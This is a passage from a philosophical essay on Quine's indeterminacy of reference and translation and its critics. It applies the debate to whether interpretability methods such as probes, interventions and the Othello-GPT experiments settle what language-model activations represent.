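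| Chases(Rex, Flo) | ⟨Flo, Tom⟩ | false | false |
| Chases(Flo, Tom) | ⟨Tom, Rex⟩ | false | false |
| Chases(Flo, Rex) | ⟨Tom, Flo⟩ | false | false |
| Chases(Flo, Flo) | ⟨Tom, Tom⟩ | false | false |

The truth values of the remaining sentences follow from these. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed. For "something" and "everything", an object d satisfies a condition on the old reading exactly when f(d) satisfies it on the new one. Every object is the proxy of some object, so checking all three animals on the new reading gives the same result as checking all three on the old. "Everything white chases something" is false on the old reading because Flo is white and chases nothing. On the new reading it is false because Tom, who is Flo's proxy, counts as "white" and "chases" nothing. Identity sentences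 also keep their truth values because f is one to one, so f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y.

The proxies can come from outside the original set of objects. Quine suggests letting "Tabitha" refer to the whole cosmos minus the cat Tabitha. People would still say "There's a cat" when they saw cats, and every theory containing the word would make the same predictions as before, so no observation could favour one reading over the other.

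For Quine, a statement about what a word refers to is always relative to some translation manual, even when the word belongs to the speaker's own language. He agrees with English speakers that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they are", but he takes this to reflect the choice of a manual that translates English into English by leaving each word alone. English speakers hardly notice the choice because they all use that manual.

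### Evans, Lewis and the search for a privileged referent

Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), tried to show that Quine's alternatives break down when words combine. Williams's *Gavagai again* (2007) presents part of Evans's case as a trilemma. Suppose "gavagai" is true of undetached rabbit parts, and the villagers have a word that they use as English speakers use "white". What is that word true of?

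If the word for "white" is true only of white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot provides a "white gavagai", because its foot is both white and a rabbit part. Making the word true of parts of white rabbits fixes this but gives the wrong result for white houses. Making it true of parts of any white thing handles houses, but a white foot is itself a white thing, so the brown rabbit again provides a "white gavagai". The American philosopher Jerry Fodor added a similar case. An ear still attached to a rabbit is both an undetached part of a rabbit and part of an ear, so it seems that "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should come out true.

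A defender of Quine can answer Evans by changing the rule for combining an adjective with a noun. The manual already uses "is part of the same animal as" where the ordinary one uses "is the same as". The defender can likewise say that "white gavagai" is true of a part if all the parts of the same animal together make up something white. The white foot of a brown rabbit then no longer counts as a white gavagai, and the rule carries over to houses if "part of the same house" replaces "part of the same animal". Fodor's case is harder to answer because patterns of assent have already fixed "and" between whole sentences. The defender would also have to change how a name combines with a predicate, and each change makes the manual more contrived.

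Williams sets out to construct rival semantic theories for a fragment of English that includes tense and possibility, rather than answer such objections one by one. His theory about stages borrows from philosophers who think that a rabbit *is* a momentary stage, with other stages as its counterparts at other times. On that view, "The rabbit was running" can be true of a stage that exists only now if an earlier counterpart ran. Williams doesn't believe that anyone could prove these theories equivalent for every sentence, as one can for theories built with proxy functions.

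Evans's more general complaint was that Quine ignored simplicity. A semantic theory in which "rabbit" is true of rabbits is simpler than one that needs special rules for adjectives, tense and counting. Quine accepts that any linguist would prefer the simpler theory. In *Word and Object* he says that linguists like to match short words with conspicuous whole objects, and he accepts this as long as nobody treats it as a law about speech. But he also counts simplicity as a reason to believe in physical objects and atoms, so he needs to explain why it supports a hypothesis about atoms but is only a convenience in a hypothesis about reference. His answer depends on whether there is any fact about reference that could make such a hypothesis correct.

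Proxy functions avoid Evans's difficulty because they are one to one. The proxies of white rabbits are exactly the things that are both proxies of white things and proxies of rabbits, or in symbols f[W ∩ R] = f[W] ∩ f[R]. The trouble with "white" arose because each rabbit has many parts, but each rabbit has only one proxy.

The American philosopher David Lewis raised a different objection to these reinterpretations in the 1980s. He argued that some candidates for reference are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit the use of the words equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural referents. On the ordinary reading of the toy language, "white" is true of two animals that share a colour, while on the new reading it is true of a brown dog and a white cat. By Lewis's standard, the cosmos minus a cat is also a poor candidate for the reference of "Tabitha",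 even if the new reading keeps the same sentences true.

Hilary Putnam had a general reply to proposals of this kind. If somebody adds "Words refer to natural things" to their theory, he said, a proxy function can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else, and the new sentence stays true. Lewis answered that reference has to respect how things really resemble and differ, regardless of what anybody's theory includes, so he wasn't adding a sentence. That seems a fair answer to Putnam, but Quine could still ask why the more natural interpretation should be correct and not just the easiest for people to use.

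Even if one accepts Lewis's principle, it helps most with the most far-fetched proxies. A rabbit is clearly more natural than the cosmos minus a rabbit, but much less clearly more natural than the region of space and time it fills. Philosophers who identify rabbits with stages don't consider stages unnatural. Requiring a causal link between words and their referents doesn't settle these cases because, as Williams points out, whatever is causally related to a whole rabbit is typically also causally related to its stages and parts. If naturalness constrains reference at all, it probably leaves a few candidates around the rabbit and removes the rest.

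### Rival translations of whole sentences

None of this changes the translation of "Gavagai" as a sentence. The rabbit, the stage and the part make the same contribution to its use, and Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complains that readers had taken the example to support a much stronger thesis. That thesis concerns the manuals' output. There can be two manuals, M₁ and M₂, such that:

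- both fit everything that speakers of either language are disposed to say, whatever happens to them; and
- for some sentence S, the translations M₁(S) and M₂(S) are not interchangeable in English.

The second condition requires the translations to differ in more than wording. Quine says they might even have opposite truth values, provided no stimulation would encourage assent to either. With the indeterminacy of reference, changes in the translation of words cancel out within a single sentence. Here the translation of the whole sentence changes, and only changes in the translation of other sentences compensate for it.

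His argument for this begins with physics. He thinks two theories could contradict each other and still agree with every possible observation. *Pursuit of Truth* has an example from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In theory A, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In theory B, space is a finite sphere and all bodies, including measuring rods, shrink as they move away from its centre, so no measurement can tell the two theories apart.

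Suppose a linguist meets a foreign physicist whose observation sentences she can translate. To translate his theoretical sentences she needs analytical hypotheses, and their support comes from the observation sentences that follow from them. But A and B imply the same observation sentences. If she has no other evidence, she can translate the physicist as believing either A or B. Questioning him further won't settle the matter, because he will answer in his own language and she can translate his answers with either manual.

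Quine admits that the linguist might not be equally free to choose either theory. Attributing B to the physicist might produce shorter and more direct translations than attributing A, or both might be so awkward that she should decide he holds neither. The two manuals tie only if A and B work about equally well, and Quine says that we can *imagine* this but gives no example. There is some reason to expect ties to be rare. Theory B needs a term for the centre of space, and theory A has nothing that corresponds to it. If the physicist has no expression for this, the manual that attributes B to him has to construct one from other phrases, which will make the translations awkward. The linguist also knows which of the physicist's sentences he derives from which others, and a physicist who is himself choosing between A and B has no evidence of that kind.

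By 1992 Quine had conceded that nobody would ever illustrate the thesis with a real language, since radical translation is rare and no one is likely to do it successfully twice for the same people. He pointed to two artificial cases. Edwin Levy's uses measurement in unusual geometries, and Quine thought it put the thesis more or less beyond question. Gerald Massey's interchanges "and" with "or" and "all" with "some" so that the two manuals conflict on every sentence, but it requires hearing everything the villagers volunteer as a denial instead of an assertion, which Quine found gratuitous. One constructed example in geometry gives little support to a claim about "countless" sentences of ordinary languages.

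Another argument for the stronger thesis starts from the weaker one. Quine borrows an example from Gilbert Harman in which the choice of referents changes the truth value of a sentence. Mathematicians can identify the natural numbers with sets in more than one way. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so that 5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, and "3 ∈ 5" ("3 is a member of 5") is true. Ernst Zermelo took each number after zero to be the set containing only the number before it, so that 5 = {4}, and "3 ∈ 5" is false. Ordinary arithmetic is the same either way. The drawback, which Harman and Quine both acknowledge, is that nobody outside set theory has any use for "3 ∈ 5", so neither translation conflicts with anything people already say.

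Under the argument from physics, how much indeterminacy of translation readers must accept depends on how much of physics they think observation leaves unsettled. Quine thought that observation failed to settle even the ordinary traits of ordinary bodies, so he expected rival translations of everyday talk about them. But he acknowledged that readers who think observation leaves only the most speculative theories unsettled need to accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories.

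### Why Quine thought there was no fact to discover

*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) emphasizes that the thesis has two parts. The first is that conflicting translations can fit all observable data. The second, more surprising part is that no fact makes any of them correct. The first part alone would be *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits several theories although one of them may be true. For example, there may be no surviving evidence of whether it rained on a certain hill ten thousand years ago, but either it rained there or it didn't. *Indeterminacy* means that there is no comparable fact for the translation manuals to get right or wrong.

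Quine separates the two kinds of indeterminacy by supposing that the choice between physical theories is settled. Suppose theory A is true and the linguist accepts it. She can still translate the foreign physicist as believing A or as believing B, so the indeterminacy of translation is "additional" to any uncertainty in physics. Quine doesn't expect brain science to settle the translation either. He says that the problem is "not one of hidden facts", and that there should be a physical difference behind every genuine difference between mental states, but there needn't be one behind every difference that people can describe in mentalistic language. On this view, all the physical truths, including those about brains, would still be compatible with each of the rival manuals.

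Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The physical facts fix whatever facts there are about correct translation.
2. The physical facts are compatible with both manuals.
3. So there is no fact about which manual is correct.

The rabbit and physics examples show at most that both manuals fit what speakers are disposed to say, but step 2 covers all the physical facts. Quine bridges this gap by claiming that behaviour is the only thing translation has to fit, and he again relies on how people learn language from one another. He thinks behaviourism is optional in psychology, but that in the study of language "one has no choice".

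In a 1968 reply to *Word and Object*, the linguist Noam Chomsky denied that translation was special. He argued that every interesting scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and that linguistics does so in the same way as physics. If rival hypotheses about a language fit all the available data, a linguist should choose the best one and take it to be true until a better one appears, as a physicist would. Yoes describes a related complaint, that "meaning" and "synonymous" could be theoretical terms like any others. According to this complaint, Quine was not entitled to require a behavioural definition of these terms in particular, because he had himself attacked the idea of testing statements one at a time against experience.

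Quine answers that linguistics is underdetermined, as physics is, and is also indeterminate. The case of the physicist is meant to show this, but it does so only if no further fact about the physicist decides between A and B. Chomsky thinks that speakers have an internal system of linguistic knowledge, much of it innate, and that a correct linguistic theory describes it. Quine's observation about learning doesn't rule this out. Children can learn only from other people's behaviour, but what they end up with also depends on what they bring to it, and two children could come away from the same lessons with different internal systems.

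*Word and Object* has a partial answer. Quine imagines the objection that a bilingual speaker must have the right translations somewhere in his nerves. He grants that the speaker's nerves contain a way of pairing sentences, but replies that a second bilingual could use both languages in the same way and have an incompatible pairing. The two would disagree only when translating. Quine concludes that neither pairing is the correct one, while Chomsky would say that the linguist has found an interesting difference between two people. Quine and Chomsky accept the same example but disagree about whether facts inside a speaker count as facts about meaning.

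The American philosopher Scott Soames raises a different problem in *Philosophical Analysis in the Twentieth Century*. He argues that the word "fix", or "determine", changes meaning between the first two steps. It might mean that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce the facts about translation. On this reading step 2 is plausible, since no description of sound waves and neurons logically implies that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. But step 1 becomes doubtful, because a fact can be real without being deducible from the physical facts. Someone could know exactly which molecules were in a glass and still need more than logic to conclude that it contained water.

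The other reading is that there couldn't be a difference in what people mean without a physical difference somewhere. This makes step 1 look reasonable, but step 2 then requires that two communities could be physically identical, with the same brains, the same history and the same rabbits around them, and still mean different things by "gavagai". Quine's examples don't show that, because they describe one community and two manuals. If one manual is correct for that community, it should be correct for a physical duplicate too. So neither reading makes both steps look secure.

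Quine would object to the second reading, since he distrusted talk about what could and couldn't be the case and had criticised "necessarily" for relying on analyticity. He could restate his challenge without such talk by asking anyone who believes in unique translations which physical facts make "rabbit" correct and "rabbit stage" incorrect. The question is fair, and later philosophers have offered answers in terms of causes, functions and history. Failing to answer it would be a reason to doubt that there is a fact about which translation is correct, but it wouldn't prove that there is none, because people were right about which glasses contained water long before anyone could say what made them right.

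The argument for indeterminacy is therefore stronger for the reference of words than for the translation of sentences. It also gives more support to the claim that rival manuals can fit use equally well than to the claim that no fact makes one of them correct. Proxy functions prove that the truth values of sentences don't fix what words refer to. Concluding that nothing fixes reference requires the further premise that only use could fix it, which Evans, Lewis and Chomsky deny in different ways.

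### What indeterminacy would take away

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine says that the indeterminacy of translation shows that the notion of a proposition is untenable. If two correct manuals translate a sentence S into English sentences with opposite truth values, the two English sentences express different propositions, and nothing makes either one the proposition that S expresses. This conclusion is stronger than the one he reached by paraphrasing "has a meaning", which was only that people could manage without meanings.

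Someone can deny that meanings are objects and still hold that every sentence has a unique content, which consists in its relations to the world. Indeterminacy would make this view false too. If the content of the bridge direction were indeterminate between the Golden Gate Bridge and big suspension bridges, there would be no fact about whether a response to the Brooklyn Bridge was a mistake.

Even the weaker thesis matters here, because a claim that something is about a bridge is a claim about reference. A person could accept every proxy function and still think that whole sentences have settled truth values, but she would have to add "on this manual" to "The direction is about the bridge", as Quine does for "gavagai". The claim would be true on that manual and false on another that fits the model's behaviour equally well.

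## Whether looking inside a system settles what its states represent

Quine's linguist can watch and question the villagers, but she never sees what happens inside them. An interpretability researcher can read or change any number in a network and rerun the same input as often as she likes. If facts about the inside of a speaker help determine what he means, as Chomsky thought, the researcher is in a much better position than the linguist to find such facts.

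### Carnap's robot

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, published five years before *Word and Object*, Carnap (1955) answered Quine's doubts about synonymy by describing how a linguist could test a claim about meaning. Two linguists study a German speaker called Karl. They agree on which actual things Karl calls "Pferd", but one translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no actual animal can show which of them is right. Carnap suggests showing Karl a picture of a horse with a horn on its forehead and asking whether he would call such a thing a "Pferd". If he says no, that is evidence for "horse".

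For Carnap, a word's *intension* is roughly the general condition a thing must meet for the word to apply to it. He imagines a linguist who studies a robot instead of a human speaker and has the robot's blueprint. She can calculate how the robot would respond to any object, including objects nobody will ever show it, so she can work out its intensions more completely than she could by asking questions. Carnap thought that if the notion of intension applied "even to a robot", it couldn't depend on the private psychology that people associated with the word "meaning".

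The bridge probe is like a very simple robot of this kind. Its blueprint is the numbers in w and b, which determine its answer to every activation, including infinitely many that no text will ever produce. But we can't tell from those numbers whether a "yes" means the Golden Gate Bridge or any big suspension bridge.

Quine could accept nearly all of this, since he never thought more answers would solve the linguist's problem. The blueprint would give the linguist a complete list of the robot's dispositions, but both rival translation manuals would still fit it. Asking about imaginary animals doesn't help with "gavagai" either, because an imaginary rabbit also has parts and stages.

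In Carnap's example, the blueprint matters because it predicts the robot's answers. It also shows how the robot produces them, and two robots could give the same answers in different ways. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines Maha driving home along a familiar route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, tried every street, or made every right turn out of habit in a town where that happens to lead to the school. Her arrival fits all three explanations, but someone who could look inside the car and her head might find out which was true.

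This is a case of underdetermination, because there is a fact about how Maha found the school. Quine had no reason to deny such facts, just as he didn't deny that a bilingual speaker's nerves pair sentences in a particular way. Facts about the inside of a system would count against his view if they favoured one assignment of content over another that fitted the system's behaviour equally well.

The researcher's evidence also resembles the linguist's. Williams and colleagues object to contrasting "mechanistic" with "behavioural" methods, because researchers often infer what a component does by changing it and watching how the model's behaviour changes. In these interventions, the later layers respond to an activation as the villager responds to a rabbit.

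### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science broadly agree on some conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these into experiments on language models. She divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. The activations for all the inputs in a task D represent a property Z, she suggests, if they meet three criteria:

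- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for a particular input.

Harding's example is a version of BERT, an older Google language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding asks what would make this explanation true and how one could find out, without claiming that it is true.

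To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to sort nouns from verbs by their activations and then tries it on new sentences. Yetman, whose information condition is nearly the same as Harding's, defines information as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) measures the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) measures the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(X) is 1 bit. An activation that always shows whether a word is a noun or a verb leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit, while one that gives no information about this carries 0 bits.

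A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cautions that what else it shows is less clear. A large probe might compute something from the activations that the model itself never computes. Researchers therefore prefer small probes and use control tasks to detect probes that have memorised the answers. A failed probe shows less than a successful one, since a different probe might have succeeded.

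To test for use, the researcher erases the noun-or-verb information and as little else as she can. If the model now judges grammar worse, it was using something that she removed. It might not have been the distinction between nouns and verbs, because one direction can carry information about several properties. Harding therefore asks whether probes for other properties, such as singular and plural, still work about as well as before. (Interventions can mislead in other ways too, and these bear on whether a network has one correct set of features.)

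Testing for misrepresentation takes two further interventions, which Harding calls *modify* and *correct*. To modify an activation, the researcher changes it so that the downstream layers treat a noun as a verb, then checks whether the model makes the expected mistakes. To correct an activation, she starts with a word like "waltzes", used as a noun, that the probe classifies as a verb. Either the model or the probe is wrong. She moves the activation to the noun side, and if the model then accepts the sentence, the mistake was probably the model's.

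The information a state carries doesn't determine whether the state misrepresents something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Mutual information doesn't have this requirement, but it doesn't identify errors either. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight to a person wearing prisms that flip the image reaching her eyes. The two people's visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are, but the person with the prisms reaches left for an object on her right. This is an error only because of how she uses the information. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, a speaker complains that most interpretability research doesn't handle this standard problem.

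Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions. He takes Harding to want correct representations to explain a system's successes and incorrect ones to explain its failures, and he replies that a system can fail with a correct representation or succeed with an incorrect one. A driver with an accurate map gets lost if she lines up its compass the wrong way round. A driver whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else does well if she stays on the highways. These examples support his reply, but they don't show that a state could be about something without being able to get it wrong, and the highway map is itself a representation full of mistakes.

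Misrepresentation is the most important criterion for the aboutness claim, but it also depends most on the researcher's choice of labels. Suppose the activation that normally occurs with verbs also occurs with nouns that are spelled like verbs, such as "waltzes". If the activation is about verbs, the model has made a mistake. If it is about words that are either verbs or spelled like verbs, the model has classified "waltzes" correctly but used an unhelpful category. Moving the activation would improve the model's judgement of the sentence in both cases, so we can't use the improvement to tell which description is right.

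### What functions add

This is an example of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with an inner state that occurs when a person sees a dog and also when she sees a horse in poor light. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about either dogs or horses in poor light, and she has made no mistake about the horse. Even when she sees a dog, the dog, the light it reflects and the image on her retina all help to produce the state, so its causes don't settle which of them it is about.

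A common reply is that what a state represents depends on what the state is for. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea extends this idea from evolved systems to systems that learn. On his account, a state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and the information helps explain how the system performs a *task function*. A task function is an outcome the system produces robustly because natural selection, learning from feedback or a similar process has stabilised it.

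Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's account to explain why a frog that catches something small and dark that isn't a fly has failed. The small dark things were usually flies, which fed the frogs, so catching flies explains why the habit survived and catching dark specks does not.

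Harding stipulates the task against which she measures a model's performance. Williams thinks a model's training can settle what its task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. The first stage of a language model's training adjusts its weights according to which word came next in the training text, whether or not the sentence was true. That stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. Developers often then train the model on human ratings of its answers, and raters can mark an answer down because it is false. Williams argues that this second stage can give the model the task of answering correctly.

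This account makes content depend on the past, which sometimes has odd results. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that the duplicate's states would have no settled content until it had begun to learn from its own successes and failures. The same should be true of a network whose weights happened to match those of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would have the same result in both networks, but only the trained one would represent anything. If Shea is right, even a researcher who knows everything about the inside of a network also needs to know how it got that way to tell what its states represent.

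A network's training history consists of physical events, so Shea's account is a serious answer to Quine's demand for physical facts that make one assignment of content correct. The account excludes some candidates, like the dark specks. But Williams describes what the frogs caught as "flies (or nutritious objects)", and both descriptions fit the history equally well, because the flies were the food. "Undetached fly parts" fits it too. Evans thought that the way words combine could exclude parts of rabbits, but showing that a frog's states combine in the same way would take a good deal of evidence.

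### Structural correspondence

Williams himself is mainly interested in representations that work like maps. A *structural correspondence* pairs items inside a system with items outside it so that relations among the inner items match relations among the outer ones. If f pairs each inner item with an outer one, then for any inner items a and b:

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

R might be the relation of lying further along a direction, and S the relation of happening later. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found roughly this in language models. When prompts mentioned historical events, the models' activations were ordered by date along certain directions.

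Such correspondences are easy to find. Suppose the activations for three events, in order of date, lie at 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 along a direction. The same numbers correspond just as well to any three things that have an order, such as three mountains ranked by height. A proxy function that replaces each event with a mountain turns the first correspondence into the second. Structure alone therefore does not settle what a vehicle is about, just as truth values did not settle what words refer to.

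For this reason, Williams requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence, which he divides into two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity: the relation among the inner items must affect later processing. If someone's neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might match some ordering in her surroundings, but nothing in her brain responds to a neuron's hue. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Fintan Mallory makes a related point about attention heads, network components that compare activations by computing dot products. Relations between activations can therefore affect what the model does next, whereas older recurrent networks have no operation that does this.

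An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gives some evidence of causal sensitivity. They found that certain layers of a language model add a particular vector to an activation when the model answers a question about the capital of Poland. Without this addition, the model would answer "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to activations that would have led to "China" or "Somalia", the model tended towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". However, the method had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it moved the right city up the model's ranking without making it the answer.

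The second condition is success relevance: the system must do better at its task because the correspondence is good. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't catch more flies as a result. With language models, it is harder to tell which correspondence matters. A pattern of activations that matches countries and their capitals probably also matches the way people write about them, since "Poland" and "Warsaw" often occur together. The model might be using only the pattern in the text, and the match with real countries might be a side effect.

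Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match the real pattern more closely, then adjusting them to match the pattern in the text, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. This works only if the two patterns differ somewhere. They probably do, because people are likely to mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

Nobody has yet done quite this experiment, but Chen and colleagues came close. They moved two models' activations for a city away from those that matched its true latitude and longitude, and both models became considerably worse at naming the country where the city lies. Williams objects that neither model was trained to give true answers, so Chen and colleagues should have measured how well the models predicted text. Williams also points out that they didn't test the rival correspondence with patterns in the text.

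A model's ordinary answers could fit both the hypothesis that it represents places and the hypothesis that it represents patterns in words about places. A clear result from an intervention on its internal states would still favour one of them, and Quine's linguist lacks this kind of evidence.

### Standards for beliefs

A state that represents nouns or places is not yet a belief, which is a state of taking something to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for states of that kind in a language model:

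- Accuracy: the state should tend to match the truth.
- Coherence: the model's verdicts should fit together logically. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial about 0.1.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should do this across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it determines what to write.

They match their accuracy criterion with Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion with hers. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in her list because a property like being a noun doesn't have a negation that could be tested in the same way. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant here, which seems reasonable, since a state that can be scored for accuracy can be inaccurate.

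Yetman describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, Levinstein and Herrmann, that shows why accuracy isn't enough. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's first LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time on six sets of statements, but their accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions of those statements, in some cases to below chance. We would expect this if a probe detected, say, whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, because adding "not" doesn't change whether they do.

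Under the coherence standard, an internal state must pass much the same test that Quine's linguist uses to identify "not", and a supposed truth direction that doesn't respond to negation fails. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, though only through something correlated with truth. He is right about the information, but a direction about familiar word pairs would make mistakes in different cases from a direction about truth, so the difference matters to the claim that a direction is about truth.

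A state that met all four standards would do much more than most probes have shown states to do. But meeting the standards still wouldn't settle what the words in the model's beliefs refer to, because reinterpreting those words with a proxy function wouldn't change any accuracy or coherence score.

### Yetman's case that language models represent

Some critics describe language models as if they only stored and recombined text. Yetman takes the clearest version of this idea to be a *look-up table*, a list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12. A system that works only by look-up should fail in the same way on inputs unlike any in its training.

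Against this, he argues that language models sometimes represent things in the sense that matters to cognitive science. A state R of a system S represents a feature z, he proposes, if four conditions hold together:

- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, so that small changes in circumstances make little difference.
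- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions don't make everything a representation. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink its printers had available, but a driver doesn't use the map to do anything connected with ink. Unlike Harding's criteria, the conditions don't tie a representation to one task. Yetman thinks having the map should help explain how somebody gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how she makes one trip.

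His case rests partly on models that succeed at tasks a lookup table should fail. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model the names of sixty colours with their codes, which list amounts of red, green and blue. They then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the experimenters had paired codes and names at random. In another condition, they changed every pair but kept the relations between the colours, as if they had rotated the whole colour space. The model scored 36% in this condition, though it can hardly have memorised such unusual pairs.

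A defender of look-up could propose a looser table that retrieves the answer for the most similar stored input. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that stores words as pairs of letters. It has no entry for "kitty", but the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator produces "chaton". He replies that storing and comparing features of inputs is already a way of representing them, so this isn't an alternative to his view. That seems right, but it also shows that his conclusion requires very little, since the translator represents letters and nothing in the example suggests that it represents kittens.

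Yetman says he is not explaining what language models represent or what determines it. If his argument succeeds, it shows that they contain vehicles that function as representations, but not whether a given vehicle has a definite content. The best-known experiment in this area provides a way to examine that question in detail.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc may change colour many times.

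In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the kind used in language models on millions of Othello transcripts. As Yetman describes them, the transcripts were lists of moves, such as A4, E6, B3, with no information about the rules or the board. The network learned to continue a game, and at its best 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. To check whether it had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained it again on games from which they had removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. On ordinary games, including many positions that couldn't have appeared in its training, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

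Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Only nonlinear probes succeeded, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and a linear probe was enough. Hazineh and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that a linear probe could read the board.

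A simplified activation with two numbers, m and t, shows how the labels could make such a difference. Let m be +1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Disc | About to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 |
| black | White | −1 | −1 |
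| white | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only m. A linear probe for "black" would compute w₁m + w₂t + b, and this score would have to be positive in both rows with a black disc and negative in both rows with a white one. But the two scores for black discs add up to 2b, and so do the two for white discs, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can use m × t, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

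Mutual information gives the same result. If the four rows are equally likely, knowing m leaves black and white equally likely, so m carries 0 bits about colour and 1 bit about ownership. Together, m and t carry 1 bit about colour.

Nanda and colleagues also added a vector at each layer to change a square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. By Yetman's conditions, the network's states represent the board, since they carry usable information about it and help to cause the network's moves. They don't always influence those moves to the same degree. Late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board, most likely because nearly every empty square is then a legal move.

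The direction that m describes represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", not whether it is black or white. When the turn passes, a black disc that nobody has flipped stays black but changes from mine to yours, and m changes sign. If the direction represented colour, m would not change. The activation as a whole contains enough information to recover both descriptions, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them.

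The two readings also predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds the vector for "mine" when White is about to move. If the vector represents ownership, the network should continue as though the disc were white. If it represents the colour black, the network should continue as though the disc were black, and different moves would be legal. The readings therefore disagree about what the direction represents, and the success of the linear probe favours "mine". The researchers' choice of labels also mattered, because Li and colleagues had sorted the discs by colour and a probe can find only a distinction that its labels mark.

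These tests don't rule out other readings. The direction might be about a disc on a board or about a complicated property of the list of moves, which is all the network received. Under the rules of Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so the disc is present exactly when that property is. Williams's method for separating the world from the text relied on cases where the two differ, such as that of Sydney and Canberra, and Othello has no such cases.

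There is even a proxy function that maps Othello onto itself. It replaces every square with its mirror image across the diagonal from A1 to H8, so that C4 changes places with D3, and F5 with E6. The four starting discs are symmetric across this diagonal, so every legal game becomes another legal game. If we reinterpret every move in the transcripts and every direction in the network as being about the mirror-image square, all the statements about who owns which square and which moves are legal keep their truth values. Every probe keeps its score, and every intervention has the result that the new reading predicts. Nothing inside the network excludes the new reading, though an account on which content depends on the social environment might, because people use "C4" for one square and not its mirror image.

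### Which claims the tests support

Interventions like those on the board directions strongly support the causal claim. Yetman's conditions require more than a causal effect. If changing a direction altered the network's moves at random, the direction would have a causal effect, but the effect wouldn't fit any proposed content. Nanda and colleagues found that the moves changed in ways that fitted a different board.

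The tests give the aboutness claim more limited support. They can show that a proposed content is wrong, as they did for "black" and "true", so anyone who thinks interpreters may assign any content they like has to explain why some assignments failed. But a researcher who reports that a direction represents "mine" has relied on her choice of labels and on a view about the network's task, and several other readings pass the tests equally well. One can treat the choice among these readings as an ordinary open question or, with Quine, as one with no fact to settle it. Nothing inside the network decides between these two views, because the rival readings agree about everything inside it.

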